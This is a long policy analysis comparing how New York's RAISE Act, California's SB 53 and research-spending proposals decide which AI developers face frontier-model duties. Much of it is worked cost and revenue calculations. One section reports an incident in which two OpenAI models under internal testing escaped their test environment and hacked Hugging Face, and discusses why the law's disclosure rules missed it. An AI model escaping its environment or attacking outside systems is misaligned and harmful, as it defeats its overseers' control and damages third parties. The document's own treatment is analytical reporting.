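Some published summaries mix up these versions. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original law as covering companies that spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million overall, which matches the March bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the passed text correctly. The Senate's website may have caused the confusion, because a commenter on *RTFB the RAISE Act* found that the site's only link to the bill's text led to different wording from the version under discussion.

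In the signed version, a model that was not distilled had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost to count as a frontier model. Its developer therefore also met the $100 million threshold for total spending, so that threshold mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. If such a company distilled one model for $40 million, the model was a frontier model but the company had no duties under the act. The company would become a "large developer", with the full duties, only when its total spending exceeded $100 million, for example after a third model at the same cost.

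The distillation clause therefore mainly extended the largest developers' duties to the smaller models they distilled from their own large ones. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, expected the bill to cover a high single-digit to low double-digit number of companies.

### The definition of compute cost

The signed version defined compute cost in four parts:

- It counted the "cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run".
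- It valued that compute at the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States".
- It used the prices at the start of training, so a later price change could not move a model across the threshold.
- It left the calculation to "the person doing the training", who had to assess the cost reasonably.

The prices are therefore those of companies that rent out chips in the United States, whatever the developer paid and wherever it trained the model. Anyone who knows the number of operations can estimate the result:

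compute cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly price

This is the European Commission's formula for training compute turned round, with a price added. Utilisation is the share of peak speed achieved. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second when it works with 16-bit numbers. With 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 an hour, a 10^26 model costs about $140 million:

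10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip hours

70 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

A developer can bring this cost below $100 million without reducing the number of operations. On the same chips at the same price, raising utilisation from 40% to 57% would do it. A faster chip would also do it, if its rental price had not risen as much as its speed. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the 10^26 run costs about $93 million.

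Developers can also train with less precise 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act counted all operations equally, whatever their precision. The next table shows how cheap each option must be for a 10^26-operation model to cost less than $100 million, again assuming 40% utilisation.

| Chip and precision | Chip hours needed | Hourly price at which the run costs $100 million |
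|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70.2 million | $1.42 |
| H100, 8-bit | 35.1 million | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit | 30.9 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 15.4 million | $6.48 |

8-bit training tends to reach a smaller share of its higher rated speed, so the actual saving is smaller than the one in the table. Even so, the Assembly committee's warning was sound. A fixed sum buys more operations as chips improve, so the $100 million condition would have exempted more and more models trained with over 10^26 operations, starting with those of the most efficient developers.

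### Several ways to value one training run

Lawmakers had good reasons to use market prices instead of a company's own accounts. Suppose a developer buys H100s for $30,000 each and keeps them busy 80% of the time. The 70 million chip hours cost about $150 million, excluding electricity, if the developer spreads the purchase price over two years, but only about $60 million if it spreads the price over five. The developer could move the cost above or below the threshold by changing the number of years, without changing the model.

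The signed RAISE Act settled some of these questions and left others open.

| Item | Treatment in the signed version |
|---|---|
| Chips the developer owns | Valued as if it had rented them |
| Private discounts | Ignored, because only published prices count |
| Failed runs and earlier experiments | Left out, because they are not the final run |
| Salaries and the purchase of data | Left out, because they are not compute |
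| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Unclear |

The change in the last row could have let developers leave out some of their training compute. The March bill counted compute "used in training a model", which plainly includes later stages. The passed text narrowed this to the final training run, so a developer might have argued that reasoning training was a separate run, or divided pretraining into stages and counted only the last.

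The act also did not specify whether to use cloud companies' on-demand hourly prices or their lower prices for long commitments, or whether large providers should count for more in the average. Google trains on chips that it designs and rents out, so its own prices would have helped set the average. If a run took 50 million chip hours, a developer that used $1.80 an hour would report $90 million, while an official who used $2.40 would get $120 million. Both figures could be reasonable, and the developer's assessment counted unless the state could show that it was unreasonable.

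The state would also have had little to check beyond the chip hours in the developer's records and perhaps in a cloud company's invoices. The March bill required developers to send the attorney general an updated total every year, but the passed version dropped this requirement. It also dropped fines calculated as a percentage of compute cost, which SB 1047 had used too. Such fines would have given developers a second reason to choose a low estimate.

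### DeepSeek-V3 under the original law

According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip hour, for a total cost of $5.576 million.

This figure covers pretraining, extra training to handle longer texts, and a short final refinement stage. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries, data and the purchase of the chips, as well as the later reasoning training that produced R1. It is therefore a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent to become able to build V3. But it is close to what the RAISE Act measured, because DeepSeek, like the Act, multiplied chip hours by a market price. The main adjustment would be to use an American price, probably the H100's, since US cloud companies had little reason to offer the H800.

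V3 fell far short of the main test, using about a thirtieth of the required operations and costing about an eighteenth of the required sum. Training a model with 10^26 operations at V3's cost per operation would cost about $170 million.

Its cost was just above the $5 million floor for distilled models, however, and would have stayed there at any price over $1.79 an hour. To bring V3 under the distillation clause, the state would then have had to prove several more things:

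- DeepSeek trained V3 on another model or its outputs, using supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers.
- The teacher was larger than V3, and V3 had similar or equivalent capabilities.
- The teacher itself exceeded 10^26 operations and $100 million.

The last of these would probably have been impossible. If the teacher belonged to another company, neither DeepSeek nor the state would know its training compute or cost, and the company that knew might not want to disclose them. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations when DeepSeek released V3, so on the public evidence no teacher could have brought V3 within the clause.

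Even with that proof, DeepSeek would have had no duties unless it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total. The clause also required the teacher model to qualify through its own training operations and cost, so a developer could distil a covered model into a second one, then use the second to train a third, and the third would fall outside the act.

### Why the governor and legislature replaced the test

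The cost test seems to have been dropped because Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's, not because anyone had shown it was unworkable. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, the law California had adopted that autumn. SB 53 uses revenue, so her proposal did too. The sponsors wanted to keep the compute-cost test but did not succeed.

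Hochul's public reasons for the changes were general. In an approval message quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She then described changes concerning safety frameworks and incident reports. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, she welcomed "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

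Technology companies had an interest in both a weaker law and a uniform one. In their press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors complained that large technology firms had spent millions of dollars on lobbying. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, praised the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Bores recalled winning the industry's support for an earlier employment bill by copying California's rule exactly.

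The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. On 27 March she signed the amendment, which moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. The cost test therefore appears to have been in force for about a week, although everyone involved had already agreed to remove it.

### What the amended law covers

According to City & State New York, a revenue test can miss developers that raise large sums from investors but sell little, and developers in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower. A start-up that spent $300 million training a 10^26-operation model would have had all the duties in the original law. Under the amended law, it has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

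The amended law also has no distillation clause, so a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Leading developers therefore no longer have to treat the small models they distil from their big ones as frontier models. The change doesn't affect an outside company with one cheap distilled model, because the original law gave it no duties either.

In other respects the amended law is broader. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations regardless of training cost, so developers no longer fall outside the law because chips get cheaper. It explicitly counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it applies to developers that have begun training and intend to pass the threshold. Frontier developers with too little revenue to be classed as large must still publish basic information about each frontier model,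 report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored these duties.

### Filing with the new office

The amendment creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement must include:

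- the company's names and its addresses in New York and elsewhere
- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years
- for a publicly traded company, anyone who owns at least 50%
- three people whom officials can contact

The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model or any other important information changes. The office can fine the developer $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. The office will also publish a list of developers that have filed, which would let outsiders notice if a developer is missing.

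Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the same office. Large frontier developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They publish their safety frameworks on their own websites, although the office may later require them to file copies.

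The disclosure statement does not have to include training compute or revenue, the two figures that determine whether a developer must file. The ownership list may help officials identify affiliates whose revenue counts, and the office can ask for more information in its forms. Unless it does, New York will learn which companies consider themselves covered, but not the figures behind that judgement or the figures for companies that decided not to file.

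## California: developer revenue added to a compute threshold

New York copied its revenue test from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The law imposes duties only on developers that meet its compute test. Their revenue then determines whether they have a light or full set of duties.

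### Who has which duties

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to pass that threshold. The total includes operations used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes later.

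A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The revenue test applies only to developers that already meet the compute threshold, so a company with $100 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A developer that starts a 10^26-operation training run has the light duties even if it has no revenue.

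| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially changed frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, review it every year, and justify material changes within 30 days |
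| Critical safety incident | Report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Models used inside the company | No duty | Send the office a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Also make none about following the framework |
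| Maximum civil penalty | None in the act | $1 million per violation |

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. Both groups of developers must also comply with the act's whistleblower protections.

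The last row of the table may matter most. As in New York, the penalty clause leaves out smaller developers, so the state can't fine them under this act for hiding an incident. The attorney general could perhaps use California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, but that route would be less certain.

### How the bill changed during 2025

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 its author, Senator Scott Wiener, turned it into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. That version had no revenue test, so anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" subject to every duty in the bill.

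On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published amendments that added a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The committee wanted to avoid burdening start-ups, and it took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The bill was supposed to put the California Report by Bommasani and colleagues into practice, although the report had advised against general measures of company size.

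The July bill also contained a finding, which the enacted law omits, that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If the finding were reliable, a revenue test would add little, but a 10^26 run may cost only about $140 million, or less on newer chips.

In September the legislature raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and gave developers below it lighter duties, whereas the July amendments had given them none. The next table shows the effect on three hypothetical developers, each with a model that meets the 10^26 compute threshold.

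| Developer's revenue | Bill before 16 July | July amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Light duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Light duties |
| $800 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

Another September change, which has had less attention, narrowed the set of models covered. The July bill applied to all of a large developer's foundation models, though the developer could explain why some posed no material risk. The final law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it excludes a large developer's small, efficient models, even very capable ones.

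The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) presents these changes as a response to the bill's opponents. The changes also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Within the industry, Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The Senate accepted the final text by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

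The legislature also made the definitions harder to change. Under the July bill, the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027, using model capabilities or money as well as compute. Bringing in poorly resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, would still have required a new law. The final version gives the review to the California Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the legislature must adopt any change.

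### Checking a company's revenue

Revenue is easier to audit than training compute because companies already measure it for other purposes. Accounting rules determine when a sale counts as revenue, outside auditors check the figures, and tax authorities and investors rely on them. Training compute has no comparable auditing profession or agreed measurement standard.

A company also has good reason not to understate its revenue. Investors value a start-up partly on its sales, so a developer that reported $490 million to stay below the threshold could lose far more in valuation than it saved on paperwork. Because developers want their revenue to grow, a revenue test answers part of Ball's objection to compute thresholds.

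Companies listed in the United States must report their revenue in audited annual accounts and in quarterly accounts that are checked less thoroughly. Before first selling shares to the public, a company must also file a registration statement with several years of audited results. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 therefore gives outsiders a much better basis for applying the revenue test than the occasional figures it announced as a private company.

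Private American companies generally don't have to publish their accounts, and SB 53 does not require developers to report their revenue to the state. If a private developer didn't disclose its revenue, the attorney general would have to request its accounts in an investigation.

The act leaves "gross revenues" undefined, which could matter for developers that sell through cloud companies. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $700 million for access to a start-up's model, and the cloud company keeps 40%. If the start-up counts as the seller under accounting rules, its revenue is $700 million, which is above the threshold. If the cloud company does, the start-up's revenue is $420 million, which is below it.

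The test includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid it by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or indirectly. A minority investor normally doesn't control the developer, so its revenue wouldn't count, however much it had invested. The act sets no percentage of ownership at which control begins.

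Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", with companies arranging their operations to stay just below $500 million in revenue. A developer could try this by letting an independent company make the sales. But few companies would reorganise a growing business to avoid crossing the threshold, because doing so mostly means publishing more documents, and the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold.

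### The revenue test applied to four developers

Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Because money from investors is not revenue, the company could have spent $140 million, less than 5% of its funds, on a training run and still had only the light duties. It would get the full duties in the January after its annual revenue passed $500 million, which might never happen if it sold nothing.

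xAI, which makes the Grok models, shows the opposite effect. SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026, so the rocket company's revenue counts towards the threshold. Elon Musk forecast in June 2025 that SpaceX would take in about $15.5 billion that year, about 31 times the required sum. Grok's own sales no longer make any difference. They may not have mattered before the merger either, since two companies that the same person controls are affiliates.

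Anthropic's growth shows how the test can lag. By the company's own account, its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $100 million at the start of 2024 to about $1 billion a year later, then passed $5 billion by August 2025. If growth during 2024 was steady in percentage terms, its revenue for that calendar year was:

($1,000 million − $100 million) ÷ ln 10 ≈ $390 million

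If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, then based on that estimate, Anthropic would have had at most the light duties all year, even while its sales were running at ten times the threshold. It would have exceeded the original $100 million threshold. The law took effect in 2026, when Anthropic's revenue for the preceding year was far above $500 million.

The lag can last almost a year for a fast-growing developer. A start-up that began selling in January 2026 and took in $3 billion by December would not have the full duties until 1 January 2027. The act gives no transition period, so the company would need a published framework at once, probably before its auditors had finished checking its 2026 accounts.

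DeepSeek-V3 is outside SB 53 regardless of revenue, because it is far below the compute threshold. If DeepSeek trained a model using 10^26 operations, it would become a frontier developer, and its revenue would matter. DeepSeek is private and does not publish regular accounts. In March 2025 it released a theoretical figure of $562,027 in daily sales, assuming it charged R1's full price for all use of its models. That comes to about $205 million a year, but DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower because much of the use was free or discounted.

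The affiliates clause could still put DeepSeek above the threshold. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, and if he controls both, High-Flyer's revenue counts too. Press reports in early 2025 put the fund's assets at about $8 billion. Suppose it charges 1% of assets and 20% of profits, a common arrangement. The 1% fee would bring in $80 million, and a return of about 26% would bring in another $420 million, for a total of $500 million. DeepSeek's safety duties in California could therefore depend on High-Flyer's returns in the Chinese stock market.

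California would also struggle to enforce either set of duties against a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The act's definition of a developer is not limited to companies in the state, but California would have little power to collect a fine from such a company or make it obey a court order.

### Sparing small firms

The case for the revenue test is that small companies should not have to do the same paperwork as Google. The act's opening findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits the compute and revenue tests with giving the law a clear, narrow scope, but doubts that a fixed compute figure will keep up as training becomes more efficient.

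This argument should get stronger as more developers pass the compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a forecast of around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If falling prices let small companies train such models, the revenue test will keep most of those companies out of the full tier without anyone having to raise the compute threshold.

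The main objection is that revenue measures a company's ability to pay rather than how dangerous its model is. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is no safer when its developer has little revenue. The legislature partly accepted this objection, also finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

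Revenue is a particularly poor guide to the danger of models whose developers publish the parameters. A developer may earn little from such a model, but anyone can copy and modify it, and the developer can't recall it. A company that sells access to an equally capable model earns more and can monitor its use or withdraw it, yet is more likely to be subject to the full duties.

The revenue test also exempts some developers that need little relief. For now, a company that can spend $140 million on a training run can afford a few people to write a safety framework. SB 53 sets no particular standard for that framework, and the developer chooses its own risk thresholds and tests. An exemption would be easier to justify if the law imposed costly duties, such as the annual audits in the July bill. The current exemption saves a well-funded start-up a modest amount of work, but the public loses the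 risk assessment for the start-up's first very large model, which may be the one outsiders know least about.

### The Department of Technology's review

By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. According to the committee's September analysis, the department may propose criteria based on capabilities as well as on compute or revenue.

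In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited comments on each of the three definitions through an online form, due by 1 June 2026. It planned information sessions on how to submit comments and told respondents that it might publish their answers under their names. The state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no completed report as of August 2026.

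The act requires the department to consider factors including comments from outsiders and any similar thresholds elsewhere. The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that let developers know early whether they are covered, and that outsiders can verify. The revenue test is fairly simple, except where affiliates are involved. Outsiders can verify it for listed companies but often not for private ones. It is weaker on early notice, because a start-up planning a training run can't be sure what its revenue will be in the year before release.

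The department has a good legal basis for recommending that money raised or spent count as an alternative to revenue. The act gives it the task of making sure that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory with no sales and $3 billion in the bank is well resourced by any ordinary meaning of the term.

It must also follow a federal definition, if one exists, as far as that fits the act's purposes. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks criticised a draft federal bill that treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He attributed the bill to Anthropic and thinks it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

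*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to regulate among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. This choice also matters to other states. Illinois and New York have now passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### An unreported incident and proposals for a stronger law

The best-known dispute over SB 53's reach in 2026 was about which incidents and models it covers, not which companies. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

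This is partly because the law defines loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 version of the bill also counted loss of control that damaged property, so it might have covered the hack, but the September amendments removed property damage from the definition.

The act may also not cover models still in training, even when it covers their developers. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a 10^26 training run, but the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the act to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

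In November, Newsom published his own recommendations, which include independent safety testing and baseline standards for "all AI developers", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Taken literally, the standards would apply to even the smallest developers, regardless of their compute or revenue.

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December, keeps a compute threshold but lowers it to 10^25. The bill would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies and strengthen enforcement. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the lower threshold would roughly double the number of models above it at the end of 2028, and more small companies would become frontier developers. Keeping the $500 million revenue test would spare many of these companies the full duties, but it would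 also exempt more of the well-funded laboratories that have little revenue.

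## The proposal to regulate by a developer's research spending

Under California's revenue test, a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on research but sells very little has only the light duties. A trigger based on research spending would close that gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed one in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They argue more broadly that the law should regulate each large AI company as a whole, rather than individual models or the ways customers use them.

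Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It has no compute threshold. They offer it as an illustration, and legislators could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or add a second condition. The duties are also undecided, and could range from publishing safety information to constant inspection like that at nuclear power stations.

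### Why regulate the company

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already update their models almost weekly and that future models may learn continuously. A law that attaches duties to each new model has to define "new", and the Commission's one-third rule for modified models addresses this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach wouldn't require the law to define when a changed model counts as new, because a company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using, and would report big decisions in between.

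Some risks also arise inside a company before it releases anything. If a developer uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the developer's other systems and staff. A developer might also have a very capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Using them together could be riskier than using either alone, and a rule applied to each model separately would miss this.

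Other risks come from a company's practices. A foreign government could steal a valuable training method from a careless developer, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

These are good reasons to make a company's duties cover all its work, but weaker reasons to use spending as the trigger, because a law could instead regulate everything done by any company with one model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be a sensible intermediate step. Their more practical arguments for spending itself are that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, that these companies' budgets change more slowly than their training methods, and that legislators without technical training can follow a budget. They also argue that a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

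### What counts as research spending

The Carnegie clause counts spending on general models, which developers train on broad data to handle many kinds of intellectual task about as well as people do. It excludes spending on systems that only classify images or process insurance claims. But it doesn't specify how to treat the costs of chips, salaries or electricity.

Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal bill, defines research spending in more detail. It counts spending on staff, data and contractors, excludes general overhead, and relies on generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules American companies follow in their audited accounts. It also lowers the threshold from $1 billion in one year to $1 billion over 36 months, an average of about $333 million a year.

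Accounting rules can change the total a lot. If a developer buys $1.5 billion of chips for research and expects them to last five years, under GAAP it would usually record them as an asset and charge about $300 million a year as an expense. The draft counts "GAAP-recognized expenditures", which could mean either the $1.5 billion or the $300 million. Tax accounts have a similar problem, because American tax law makes companies spread the cost of research done abroad over 15 years.

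The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, avoids this problem by counting money "paid or incurred" for AI development, regardless of how the company records it in its accounts, so the whole $1.5 billion would count immediately.

Shared costs are harder to classify, because developers use the same chips to train models, which counts as research, and to answer customers' questions, which does not. If a company spends $1.3 billion on computing, its research total is $910 million if it attributes 30% of that spending to customers and $1.04 billion if it attributes 20%. The main evidence for either split is in the company's own records. Listed companies publish a figure for research and development, but it can also cover work on phones or cars.

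The US tax credit for research gives companies a reason to classify more of their work as research, which partly offsets the incentive to classify less. Reporting a high figure to the tax authorities and a low one to the safety regulator would be risky, but tax returns are confidential, so the regulator might never see the difference.

The proposals also differ in how soon the duties start. Suppose a developer's spending passes $1 billion in February 2027. Under Ball's draft, the developer has 120 days to publish a safety framework after its audited accounts first show that spending. If auditors finish the 2027 accounts in March 2028, the deadline falls in July 2028. The FRONTIER Act applies its threshold on the first day of every month and, once the act has been in force for a year, gives a new large developer 90 days to comply. The Carnegie clause could apply earliest because it counts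 planned spending, but a regulator would have to prove what the company planned.

### Joint ventures and harmless research

Ball's draft adds affiliates' spending to a developer's own and treats ownership of 25% of the votes as control. Suppose four companies each hold a quarter of the votes in a joint venture. Over 36 months, the venture spends $400 million on frontier research and each owner spends $200 million of its own. The combined total is $1.2 billion, so the draft could cover the venture. If control required a majority of the votes, only the venture's own $400 million would count.

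The FRONTIER Act sets no percentage, and its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly, which looks like a drafting mistake.

A company might also spend heavily on harmless models. Ball's draft lets a developer exclude a model from its safety framework if the model can't pose a material catastrophic risk and the developer explains why, but the company remains covered. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on any kind of AI, but only for companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A carmaker that spent $140 million on one such model would pass the $1 billion threshold if it also spent $900 million on self-driving software.

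### Spending, revenue and the cost of one run

Some proposals combine spending with revenue. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) suggested a cutoff of about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California's Assembly committee took its first revenue figure from this proposal but did not adopt the spending cutoff. Anthropic (2026) now recommends covering developers of models above 10^25 FLOP if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

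Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer must have both spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months.

The next table shows how these tests apply to two invented companies. Each has trained one model with just over 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $140 million, and each company's yearly figures have stayed the same for three years.

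| Test | Laboratory: $2 billion research, $10 million sales | Software firm: $200 million research, $2 billion AI sales |
|---|---|---|
| New York's original cost test | Full duties | Full duties |
| California's revenue test | Light duties | Full duties |
| Carnegie spending clause | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Not covered | Not covered |

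The laboratory's largest training run accounts for only 7% of its yearly research spending. If the laboratory had instead spent the money on forty runs of $50 million each, it would still have been covered by the Carnegie clause but not by New York's original cost test.

The FRONTIER Act exempts the laboratory from the large tier because its sales over three years come to only $30 million. This is odd, because a company with a huge research budget and almost no sales is the clearest case for a spending test. Interest might change the result if it counts as revenue, since a laboratory with $2 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $80 million a year, but the bill doesn't define gross revenues. Anthropic's "either/or" test avoids the problem.

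### DeepSeek's total spending

DeepSeek has not published its total spending, and V3's training cost of $5.576 million covers only part of it. The $1 billion threshold is about 180 times that training cost.

At the $2 per chip hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, $1 billion would pay for about 57,000 chips running continuously for a year, or 19,000 for three years. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. According to an unconfirmed outside estimate from early 2025, DeepSeek and its sister hedge fund, High-Flyer, had about 50,000 chips between them. Using all of these for general models for a full year would have cost about $876 million, just under the Carnegie threshold before salaries. Three years at that rate would be far above the threshold in Ball's draft. But High-Flyer presumably used some of the chips for trading, which wouldn't count.

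An American regulator would struggle to get a better answer, because DeepSeek could ignore a request for its accounts. If the regulator established that DeepSeek had spent enough, the Carnegie clause would cover V3, R1 and all of DeepSeek's other general models without anyone measuring their compute or capabilities. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold would still exclude V3.

### Small companies, split accounts and capture

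A small company can build a dangerous model while spending much less than the $1 billion threshold. Magic's efficient training run cost about half a million dollars, so $1 billion would pay for 2,000 such runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread well beyond the largest developers and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the rest. They reply that the leading companies will still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. That is reasonable, but spending is a poor replacement for triggers that could cover a small developer. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

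Large developers might try to stay below the threshold by dividing their research among several companies. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, using common-control tests in banking and similar tests in labour law. An artificial split would also be easy to notice because so few companies are near the threshold. These safeguards would be less effective against a developer that moves costs from research to customer service within one company.

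Another small problem is that the FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation toward its threshold. A developer with $980 million in counted spending could cross the threshold by spending another $20 million on testing its models for danger.

A high threshold spares start-ups the paperwork, so if the rules entrench large firms, it is more likely to be through those firms' influence over regulators than through compliance costs. Ball warns that regulators tend to defer to the companies they oversee when those companies know more about the technology. Ball proposes that government license several competing private regulators. Developers that opted in to their oversight would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

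An article in Lawfare discusses a different arrangement borrowed from finance, in which one self-regulatory organisation makes binding rules for all frontier developers under government supervision. The executive branch is considering this arrangement, and critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation. It would have only a handful of members, so the largest developers could have a great deal of influence over their own rules.

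### What banking law shows about size thresholds

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedent for regulating companies is financial regulation. Drug regulators approve individual products, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A serious mistake by a bank can make its products risky overnight, so supervisors oversee the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks, since a security failure or a new attack can make a widely used model unsafe after its release.

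After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Several other rules, including a cap on debit-card fees, applied from $10 billion. Ball acknowledged in the 2024 Hyperdimensional post that economists have "thoroughly documented" the incentive problems these tiers create.

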